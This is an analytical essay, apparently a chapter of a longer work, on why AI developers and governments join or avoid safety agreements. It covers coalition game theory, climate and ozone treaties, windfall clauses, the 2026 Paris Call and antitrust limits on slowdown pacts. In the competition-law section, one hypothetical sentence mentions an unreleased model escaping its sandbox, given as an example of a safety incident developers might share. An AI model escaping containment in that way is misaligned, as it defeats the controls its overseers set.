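California can fine a developer that does business there, but nobody can force a foreign government or its companies to join an agreement. Each party joins only if it expects to be better off as a member. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first applied this test to price-fixing cartels in 1983 and later to environmental treaties, as Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues recount in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026).

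### A coalition of three

Suppose ten developers can each contribute to a shared safety project. Each developer that contributes gives up 2.5 units and brings a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself, so a developer that contributes alone loses 1.5. If all ten contribute, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

Suppose some of them form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members jointly. A coalition of two wouldn't contribute, because each contribution costs 2.5 and brings the pair only 2 in total. A coalition of three would, because each contribution brings its members 3 in total. Each member gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while each of the seven outsiders gets 3 without contributing.

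No member leaves a coalition of three, because the other two would stop contributing and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. No fourth developer joins, because it would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 instead of 3. At any size above three, a developer gains 1.5 by leaving, because the others keep contributing. In a coalition of ten, for example, it would get 9 instead of 7.5. Three is therefore the only stable size at which anyone contributes, and it produces a total gain of 22.5 out of a possible 75.

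*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick, because a coalition does more when a party joins and less when one leaves. In this example, the stick deters a member from leaving only if its departure would make the others give up.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett applied this reasoning to treaties. He found that self-enforcing environmental treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource, and that they tend to have the fewest members when cooperation would bring the largest gains. Changing the cost of a contribution in the example shows why.

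| Cost of a contribution | Size of the stable coalition | Payoff to each if all ten contribute | Share of the possible gain that the stable coalition achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 30% |
| 5.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

When contributing takes little from each party, full cooperation among all ten is worth a lot, but contributing is already worthwhile for members when only two or three join, so the rest can stay out. When contributing takes nearly as much from a party as it gives the ten combined, it is worthwhile only if all ten join, so they all do, for a gain of 0.5 each. Barrett (1998) concluded in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others.

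Most models of this kind produce coalitions of two to four countries, although different assumptions about costs can make larger ones stable. Stability also depends on what a member expects to happen after it leaves. Grabisch and colleagues describe work by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis in which countries think further ahead. In a coalition of six, each developer gets 3.5. If one left, two more would gain by following it, leaving three members, and the first to leave would get only 3. A farsighted member therefore stays. By the same reasoning, a coalition of nine is stable but one of ten is not. Large agreements may be less fragile than Barrett's result suggests, provided their members believe that one departure would set off others.

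These models also treat a coalition as a single player once its members have signed. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) acknowledges that this leaves out a coalition's internal politics. For AI developers, the assumption also ignores the problem of catching members that cheat.

### Bringing the others in

Staying out saves a developer 1.5 in the example, so any reward or penalty worth more than 1.5 should bring it in.

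A minimum-participation clause turns the agreement into an assurance contract, which lapses unless enough parties sign. If all ten must sign, a developer that refuses stands to lose 7.5. But the other nine could still get 6.5 each by going ahead without it, and would get nothing if they cancelled. A developer that expects them to go ahead will refuse and collect 9. With a minimum of three, the threat to cancel would be credible, because two members alone wouldn't contribute anyway, but the clause would add nobody to the coalition.

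Grabisch and colleagues find that charging members a fee to leave can enlarge a stable coalition. They point out that countries do leave treaties, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol and the United States with the Paris Agreement. An exit fee above 1.5 would keep all ten developers in the coalition once they had joined. But it gives outsiders no reason to join, and it might deter a developer that wants to remain free to leave.

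*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes penalising countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In Nordhaus's model, which divides the world into 15 regions, no region joins without the tariff.

Suppose the carbon price is $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to join the other rich countries. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

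| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

About 70% of the improvement comes from tariffs that the United States would itself levy on the remaining outsiders, and this income disappears once everyone joins. Nordhaus estimates that if the United States were the only outsider, even a 2% tariff would still be just enough to give it a reason to join, because the tariff would cost it $10 billion a year and staying out would save it $8.2 billion. The tariff also benefits the countries that impose it. But Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he wants to change trade law to forbid retaliation, which China would be unlikely to accept.

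A club must also be large enough for its penalty to work. If each member can impose a loss of 0.2 on each outsider, three members can impose only 0.6, which is too little to make outsiders join. Once eight have joined, the loss is 1.6, and the last two join as well. The club therefore either stays at three or grows to ten, depending on whether it reaches the size at which the penalty makes outsiders join. In AI, one or two governments that control large markets or the supply of chips could impose most of the penalty themselves.

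A club that demands more of its members can achieve less. In Nordhaus's model, nearly every region joins when the target carbon price is $25, even with low tariffs. At $100, some regions stay out even when the tariff is 10%, and with medium tariffs the global average carbon price is lower than with a $50 target. At that higher target, so many countries prefer paying the tariff to joining that the club becomes too small for the tariff to hurt them.

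*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2021) likewise shows that a coalition can be large, and can grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. In the ten-developer example, suppose each member counts the other members' gains at only 40% of their value. This raises the number of members needed to make contributing worthwhile to five. A coalition of five is then stable, because if one member left, the other four would stop contributing. It achieves half of the possible gain instead of 30%.

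Access to something valuable can persuade parties to join an agreement, just as a penalty for staying out can. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for a joint laboratory that would pool its members' resources and talent. The laboratory attracts members only if outsiders can't use what it produces. But if it produces safety research, everyone is safer when outsiders use it too. Computing power is a better reward, because withholding it from a developer does not make that developer's models more dangerous.

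The United States restricts China's access to chips, and it tightened the restrictions just before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But the restrictions give China a reason to join a safety agreement only if joining would lift them. If an outsider loses 2 whether or not it signs, it is still 1.5 better off staying out.

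Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the example, a fourth developer needs a payment of 1.5 to make up for what it loses by contributing, while its contribution brings the three founders 3 in total. If the founders recruited all seven outsiders this way, each founder would end up with 4 instead of 0.5, and each recruit with 9 instead of 3. But every developer would rather be a recruit than a founder, so nobody wants to join early. Paying developers to slow down also rewards them for threatening to go fast.

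*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes to avoid this by having every member pay into a common fund, which refunds money to those that cut emissions. An AI version could refund developers for safety work that an evaluator had confirmed, but somebody would still have to persuade them to pay in.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol combined several of these remedies and worked. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987 to limit CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

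| Remedy | In the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|
| Minimum participation | The treaty took effect only after 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it |
| Penalty on outsiders | Members restricted trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty |
| Side payments | From 1990, a fund paid the extra costs of developing countries |
| Easier terms for some | Developing countries had ten more years to comply |

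*Earth stewardship* partly credits the threat of trade restrictions, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The payments probably mattered too, since China and India ratified only after the fund was agreed. Nobody can say how much each remedy contributed. Once every country had joined, members had no outsiders left to penalise.

AI developers will probably find it harder to cooperate on safety than countries found it to phase out CFCs. The American government calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did the same, so the largest party had little reason to free-ride. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute for moving quickly. Trade restrictions also work much better on refrigerators than on a model that anyone can download.

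### Leaders and laggards

Even when a deal would benefit everyone, the parties may disagree about its terms. Suppose a leading developer and a laggard are considering two rules. A freeze would keep each in its present position, while a common ceiling would stop the leader at an agreed level and let the laggard catch up.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 | 4 |
| Freeze | 20 | 6 |
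| Common ceiling | 13 | 13 |

Either rule is better for both developers than no agreement, and each produces a total of 26. But the leader wants the freeze and the laggard wants the ceiling. If the leader offers a freeze, the laggard risks 2 by holding out and may gain 7, so holding out is worthwhile if it sees more than a 22% chance that the leader will give in. If the laggard offers the ceiling, the leader needs only a 12.5% chance that the laggard will give in. Each can therefore rationally refuse a deal that would benefit it. If both refuse, the leader gets 12 and the laggard gets 4.

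More parties make the problem worse. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that share a gain of 300 and decide by majority. If they start with 100 each, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them 120, keep 100 and leave the other with 80. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by agreeing on a different one, so no division is stable. For this reason Nordhaus prefers a single carbon price, without payments between members, to a separate target for each country.

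Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model is similarly simple, leaving little to negotiate except the number of days. But the same wait would hurt some developers more than others, because one with a narrow lead may lose it while one with a wide lead would not. *Does the grand coalition form?* assumes that members permanently fix the division of gains when they sign, and suggests that letting them renegotiate would change which coalitions form. Positions in AI change within months, so a laggard that accepted a small share in January may be strong enough by December to ask for more.

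### Giving away the prize

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. It could also reduce conflict between developers and slow the race, because winning would be worth less to them. In Gan's baseline, a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger by at least 8.3%. That threshold would fall to about 5.8% if developers gave away half of the prize, and to 0.75% if they gave away all of it.

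*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the race model by Armstrong and colleagues to examine whether developers would sign such a clause. In one example, two developers have capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, and each considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23% and each developer's expected payoff is 0.58, where winning safely is worth 1.

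If the winner has to give everything away, neither developer gains by cutting corners and the risk falls to zero. Each then gets 1 − *d*, where *d* is how much worse it considers donating the money than keeping it, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With two developers, signing is worthwhile if *d* is below 0.42. With five, the risk without a clause is 45%, and signing is worthwhile for any *d* up to 0.67. Developers in a more dangerous race are more willing to sign because they have less to lose by giving up the prize.

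Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every developer signs, so the leader can veto it. A developer so far ahead that it can win without cutting corners would give up money and gain nothing by signing. If *d* is 0.6 and everyone knows who is ahead, a leader with a 50% chance of avoiding disaster would still accept a suitable clause, but one with a 90% chance would refuse. The best time to sign is therefore before anyone has a clear lead.

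The clause also has to hold after one developer wins, when the winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. OpenAI's cap on shareholders' returns was a similar promise, and the company removed it long before any windfall arrived. A clause about profits would do even less for governments that want AI for military power, because they can't donate a strategic advantage the way a company can donate profits.

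### The Paris Call and its absentees

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signatories of the resulting declaration, and says that others could still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, without the Japanese company Sakana AI.

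The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signers committed to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

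The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Six weeks earlier, some of these non-signatories had accepted a different agreement, the White House Accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord, a single page with no penalties or timetable. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described it as "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and Amazon were at the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign it.

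| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Chinese developers | No | No |

The Paris Call has none of the remedies that worked for ozone. It takes effect no matter how few sign, outsiders lose nothing, and members get nothing that outsiders can't have. It is still a weak test of the theory, because signing is so small a burden that the countries that stayed out may have done so for diplomatic reasons. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries at the same forum signed a declaration on protecting children from AI. Protecting children does much less to weaken a government's position in the AI race.

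A long list of signers can also make an agreement look more effective than it is. Grabisch and colleagues cite a model in which large climate coalitions are stable only if they include countries that contribute little, so membership grows while emissions hardly fall. Similarly, Sierra Leone's signature on an AI agreement is welcome, but it doesn't slow the development of frontier models.

The United States and China have dealt with each other directly instead. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. According to BigGo Finance, their leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" at the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said the leaders also want humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should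 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nordhaus's analysis predicts something like this, because its stable coalitions among countries of different sizes are pairs of similar countries, beginning with the two largest. So far the two countries have announced principles and a channel for talks, but no limit that either could verify.

A rule can cost open-weight developers much more than it costs others. A company that sells access to its model can monitor users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but a company that publishes the weights can do neither, so a rule requiring both would stop it from publishing them. If joining costs such a developer 5 instead of 1.5, a penalty of 2 for staying out brings in everyone else but not that developer, whose absence may matter most.

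The Paris Call avoided this problem with softer wording. In it, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral AI, which publishes many of its models, and Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them, could both sign this version.

### Is a small core enough?

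The best argument for starting with a small core is that frontier AI has few important parties. A coalition of three achieves 30% of the possible gain when there are ten equal developers, but 75% when there are four. If the leading model is the main source of danger, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the laggards' absence matters even less. The core could also grow, since *International Agreements on AI Safety* predicts that a treaty between the United States and China would give other states a powerful incentive to sign. Even rival agreements may help. On climate, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues for negotiating only with the twenty or so largest emitters, because emissions would fall even if those countries split into two or three competing treaties.

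However, outsiders in a race not only benefit from the members' restraint but also gain ground because of it. In Gan's baseline, an outsider that is level with three members has a 25% chance of winning the prize. If the members fall a year behind, its chance rises to 45%, so the agreement itself makes staying out more attractive. An outsider's models may also cause a disaster. And protection against misuse is only as strong as the weakest safeguards, so one capable open-weight model can undo much of the members' work.

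How much a core group can achieve therefore depends on the project. A few developers can produce safety research or a new test that everyone can use, but they can't keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long if others are about to publish it.

If only the core limits its pace, it can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. Suppose the members are six months ahead and slow to half speed while outsiders continue at full speed. The outsiders catch up after 12 months, by which time the members have given up six months of progress. If the members slow to a quarter of full speed, the outsiders catch up after eight months, and the members have again given up six months of progress.

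The delay is longer if something slows the outsiders too. If they advance at 80% of full speed, perhaps because they have fewer chips or can no longer copy the leaders' newest work, members at half speed keep their lead for 20 months and delay the frontier by ten. That is four months more than if the outsiders advanced at full speed. Open-weight developers trail by three to twelve months, so if they are the ones catching up and the core can't slow them, the core can delay the frontier by no more than that.

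## When competition law permits or blocks cooperation

A core group that agrees to slow down may be breaking the law. Competition law, or antitrust law in the US, exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. If the players in the first prisoner's dilemma were two shops, cooperating would mean keeping prices high, and defecting would mean undercutting the other shop. Their customers would be better off if both defected. Governments therefore try to make cartel members defect by refusing to enforce price-fixing contracts, fining the firms that make them and often sparing the first member to confess. Safety agreements differ from cartels because customers and bystanders may also suffer when cooperation fails. But they can look like cartels from outside, because a few large companies are agreeing to hold back something that people want to buy.

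### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that slows down alone doesn't violate it, even if it does so because it expects its rivals to follow. The mutual restraint that emerges in repeated games is therefore lawful as long as nobody arranges it, but the parties to a stag hunt would learn to trust each other by talking.

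Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. The plaintiff then has to prove only that the agreement existed. Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The defendants can then show benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. The choice between these methods often decides the case. The legal scholar Michael Carrier found in 2009 that courts had disposed of 97% of recent rule-of-reason cases at the first step, because the plaintiff couldn't show harm.

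US antitrust law doesn't let competitors defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, even when the harm is to public safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Even under the rule of reason, defendants have to show that their agreement helps competition in some way, for example by giving customers a product they can trust. This is a problem for AI developers who want to agree on a slower pace, because the usual argument for slowing down is that competition makes AI dangerous.

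Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and any one defendant may have to pay the whole sum. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which dates from 1984, reduces this risk for joint ventures in research and production. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses.

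Suppose a joint project is worth $5 million to a developer, but customers might convince a court that it had cost them $30 million. With triple damages the developer risks $90 million, so the project is worthwhile only if the chance of losing in court is below 5.6%. If the developer has notified the government, it risks only $30 million, and the limit rises to 16.7%. A small doubt about the law can therefore stop a useful project. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this chilling effect is a danger in itself, because it may deter even cooperation that would survive in court.

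The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research findings, so well-drafted safety research agreements should qualify. It does not protect agreements that restrict output. Felstead regards this as the main gap in the law for AI safety, since a pause restricts output.

### The European test

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement on the pace of AI development fits that description closely. But Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable, and the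 agreement must not let the parties eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement meets all four conditions, and must prove that it does if challenged.

In 1999 the European Commission used this test to approve an agreement among companies that sold more than 90% of Europe's washing machines. They had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models. Customers could no longer buy some cheap machines, but the Commission estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient ones.

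In 2021, by contrast, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The three had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so. Their agreement limited quality, unlike the washing-machine makers' agreement, which set a minimum. The case led to the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on limits to technical development.

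An agreement to slow down AI could plausibly meet the condition about consumers. If a delay costs each customer €100 and a catastrophe would cost each of them €1 million, lowering the risk by just 0.01 percentage points would offset the cost of the delay. However, developers would struggle to prove even that small a reduction, because nobody can measure the risk well. They would also have to show that nothing less than an agreement would work. Gan's model partly supports this, because in it one developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. But the Commission could answer that a law would work as well as a private agreement.

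### Five kinds of cooperation

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper by Felstead, lists ways developers could work together, from sharing information about incidents to pausing. Competition law treats these forms of cooperation very differently.

| Cooperation | Likely treatment in the United States | Likely treatment in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason, with little risk | Usually lawful without an exemption |
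| Joint research | Rule of reason, with lower damages after notice | Automatic exemption for rivals with up to 25% of the market between them, otherwise case by case |
| Common test standards | Rule of reason | Usually lawful if the process is open and the standard voluntary |
| Refusing to release models that fail | Rule of reason at best, but possibly a boycott or a limit on output | Needs Article 101(3), with the washing machines as a precedent |
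| Agreeing to develop more slowly | Possibly illegal outright | Needs Article 101(3), without a close precedent |

The legal risk in sharing safety findings comes from the other information developers reveal with them. A report that an unreleased model escaped its sandbox may also disclose what the model can do and when it will go on sale, and rivals who know each other's launch dates have less reason to compete hard. The race models discussed earlier provide another reason not to reveal how close a rival is. Both concerns favour describing the fault in detail and disclosing as little as possible about the model. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it at least as well.

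Most forms of joint research are lawful, including sharing computing power for safety tests. Felstead quotes the EU's view that such cooperation works best when the partners bring complementary skills or assets. But rivals can use a joint project to avoid outdoing each other. In 1969 the American government accused the big carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. Economic theory also predicts that firms with a joint research budget will do less research than they would separately, if little of that research would have leaked to rivals. Partners are safer legally, and probably do more research, if each stays free to work on its own.

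Companies can write common standards to exclude their competitors. In the 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members voted 394 to 390 against allowing plastic pipe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the steel companies' conduct. If a few AI developers designed a test of AI models around their own systems, a competitor, such as an open-weight developer, could bring a similar claim.

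A developer can lawfully decide not to release its own model after it fails a common test. Developers take a greater legal risk if they promise each other not to release such a model, and a greater one still if they cut off a company that does. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater manufacturer complained that gas companies refused to supply gas for its product because the product had failed their association's tests. The manufacturer said its competitors had influenced those tests. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. Chipmakers or cloud companies that refused to serve a developer because its model had failed a test would be in a similar position to the gas companies.

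Agreements to slow development are the hardest form of cooperation to defend. Felstead considers a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them pause similar work until they have dealt with the danger. He writes that this could be the most useful measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output. He raises the same concern about the clause in OpenAI's charter that promises to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which would create an agreement.

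Conditional pledges also carry legal risk, because to a lawyer they look like offers that rivals can accept. A unilateral promise carries much less of that risk, but it is much less effective against a rival that wants to race.

Competition law is most lenient towards cooperation that does little to slow the race. In Gan's model, a common rule on speed lowers the risk far more than extra safety work does. This helps explain why developers that already share safety research still want legal protection.

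### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in Northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers to these services in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to slow down, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable.

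*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. They cite Altman's reply that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. A day after that reply, OpenAI disclosed that it had already been working with two of the other companies for several weeks.

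The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that replaces "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Both sides say they fear that AI could kill everyone, and the plaintiffs' lead lawyer argues that this could happen if profit-seeking companies control safety through agreements among themselves.

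The plaintiffs' hardest task is to prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), courts have dismissed complaints that allege similar conduct without facts that make an agreement plausible. "Dario is right" is weak evidence of an agreement because nobody had specified any terms to accept, and none of the four companies has adopted an overall speed limit that the others could check. The law also strongly protects calls for government action. The weeks of joint work would help the plaintiffs more, but only if the companies discussed pace as well as safety methods.

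Proving the loss would be difficult too, because the court would have to estimate how good AI would have been without the alleged agreement. But even a loss of $2 a month for each of 50 million subscribers would come to $1.2 billion a year, or $3.6 billion after damages are tripled. The plaintiffs are also asking for an injunction, which could matter more than the damages if it barred the companies from discussing the pace of AI development at all.

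The four companies did not immediately respond when Huamani asked for comment the day after the filing. News reports up to early December mention no formal answer or ruling.

### Who wants an exemption

Anthropic had been asking for clearer rules since at least 2024, when it told a federal agency that regulators should explain what safety coordination the law permits. In September, Amodei asked for a waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", which the government could enable without taking part. Altman wanted common federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for them or for an exemption. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant joint research and testing and Amodei meant the pace of development.

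Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, leans towards Altman's view, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors the harder question of whether coordinating the rollout of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

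Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, the companies seemed to be asking for more than the narrow waiver Amodei had described. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline indicates that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out.

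President Trump had also rejected the companies' calls for regulation, saying that strong rules would bankrupt them. His claim fits poorly with the idea that the companies were trying to keep out competitors, though a rule imposed by the government differs from an exemption that companies can use as they like.

Felstead proposes several remedies short of a general exemption. They protect developers against different plaintiffs, which matters because consumers, not the government, brought the September lawsuit.

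| Remedy | Against the government | Against private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Good protection | Little |
| A "business review", in which the Justice Department comments on a specific plan | Good protection for that plan | Little |
| Extending the NCRPA to pauses that reduce a demonstrated risk | Rule of reason instead of outright condemnation | The same, and lower damages |
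| An exemption for sharing information about AI risks | Full protection for sharing | Full protection for sharing |

The government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson had voted to keep them, which gave Felstead some hope in March 2026 for new ones. But Ferguson's remarks in September make permissive guidelines on pace less likely. The last remedy has a precedent in a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks. This remedy would help with incident reports but wouldn't cover a slowdown.

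Informal approval from the White House would not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. Officials can offer protection when a statute authorises it. In 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision, with a legal defence against antitrust claims.

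### Rules that shut out smaller rivals

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they offer a way to structure safety talks. Such suspicion rests on a standard result in economics. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its rivals more.

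Suppose a safety rule requires tests that cost every developer 50 a year. A large developer earns 1,000 a year before paying for them, and a small one earns 40. The small developer closes, and the large one earns another 60 from the small one's former customers. The large developer ends up 10 ahead even if the tests never find a fault, so its support for the rule is not evidence that the rule makes anyone safer.

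If the rule instead costs each developer 5% of its earnings, the large one pays 50 and the small one pays 2. The small developer stays in business, so the large one has no customers to gain and would support the rule only for the sake of safety. Scaling the cost to a company's size protects small companies and makes a large company's support better evidence that it cares about safety.

Privacy law provides some evidence for this concern. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but persisted in advertising. AI safety rules could have a larger effect, because testing a frontier model requires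 scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

Supporters of common rules reply that the rules can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models exceed a computing-power threshold. These thresholds protect start-ups well but do less for a well-funded challenger close to the frontier. They don't help large open-weight developers, which find some safety rules much harder to meet.

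Limits on pace can even favour challengers. In the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, a freeze preserved the leader's advantage, but a common ceiling helped the laggard far more than the leader. An agreement to slow down therefore protects incumbents mainly if it also keeps their rivals from catching up.

Shutting out competitors to make AI safer would be a poor trade, even though most race models predict less danger with fewer developers. In Gan's main case, going from four developers to three lowers the risk far less than a common rule does with all four still in business. Felstead notes the near-monopolies in advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and wants antitrust authorities to keep pursuing such cases while making room for safety work.

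He proposes pauses only in response to specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and the process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review.

| Design choice | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A specific safety trigger | Companies slowing down because new models are expensive |
| An expiry date and outside review | A temporary limit that becomes permanent |
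| A minimum standard that anyone may exceed | A pact not to be safer than necessary, as among the German carmakers |
| Independent testers who give rivals only a verdict | Companies learning each other's costs and launch dates |
| Limits on how many votes one industry group can hold | A packed meeting, as with the steel pipes |

If developers decide when the trigger for a pause has occurred, they can declare a danger whenever a pause would suit them. An exemption from competition law would therefore need an outside body with the power to reject their claim.

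Developers would not need an exemption if Congress set the limit itself, because companies that each obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. Antitrust law also lets them lobby together for such a law, even if it would hurt their competitors. Legislation is therefore safer for the developers, but not necessarily for smaller rivals, who could not challenge it under the Sherman Act as they could a private agreement.

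## Joint bodies and what holds them together

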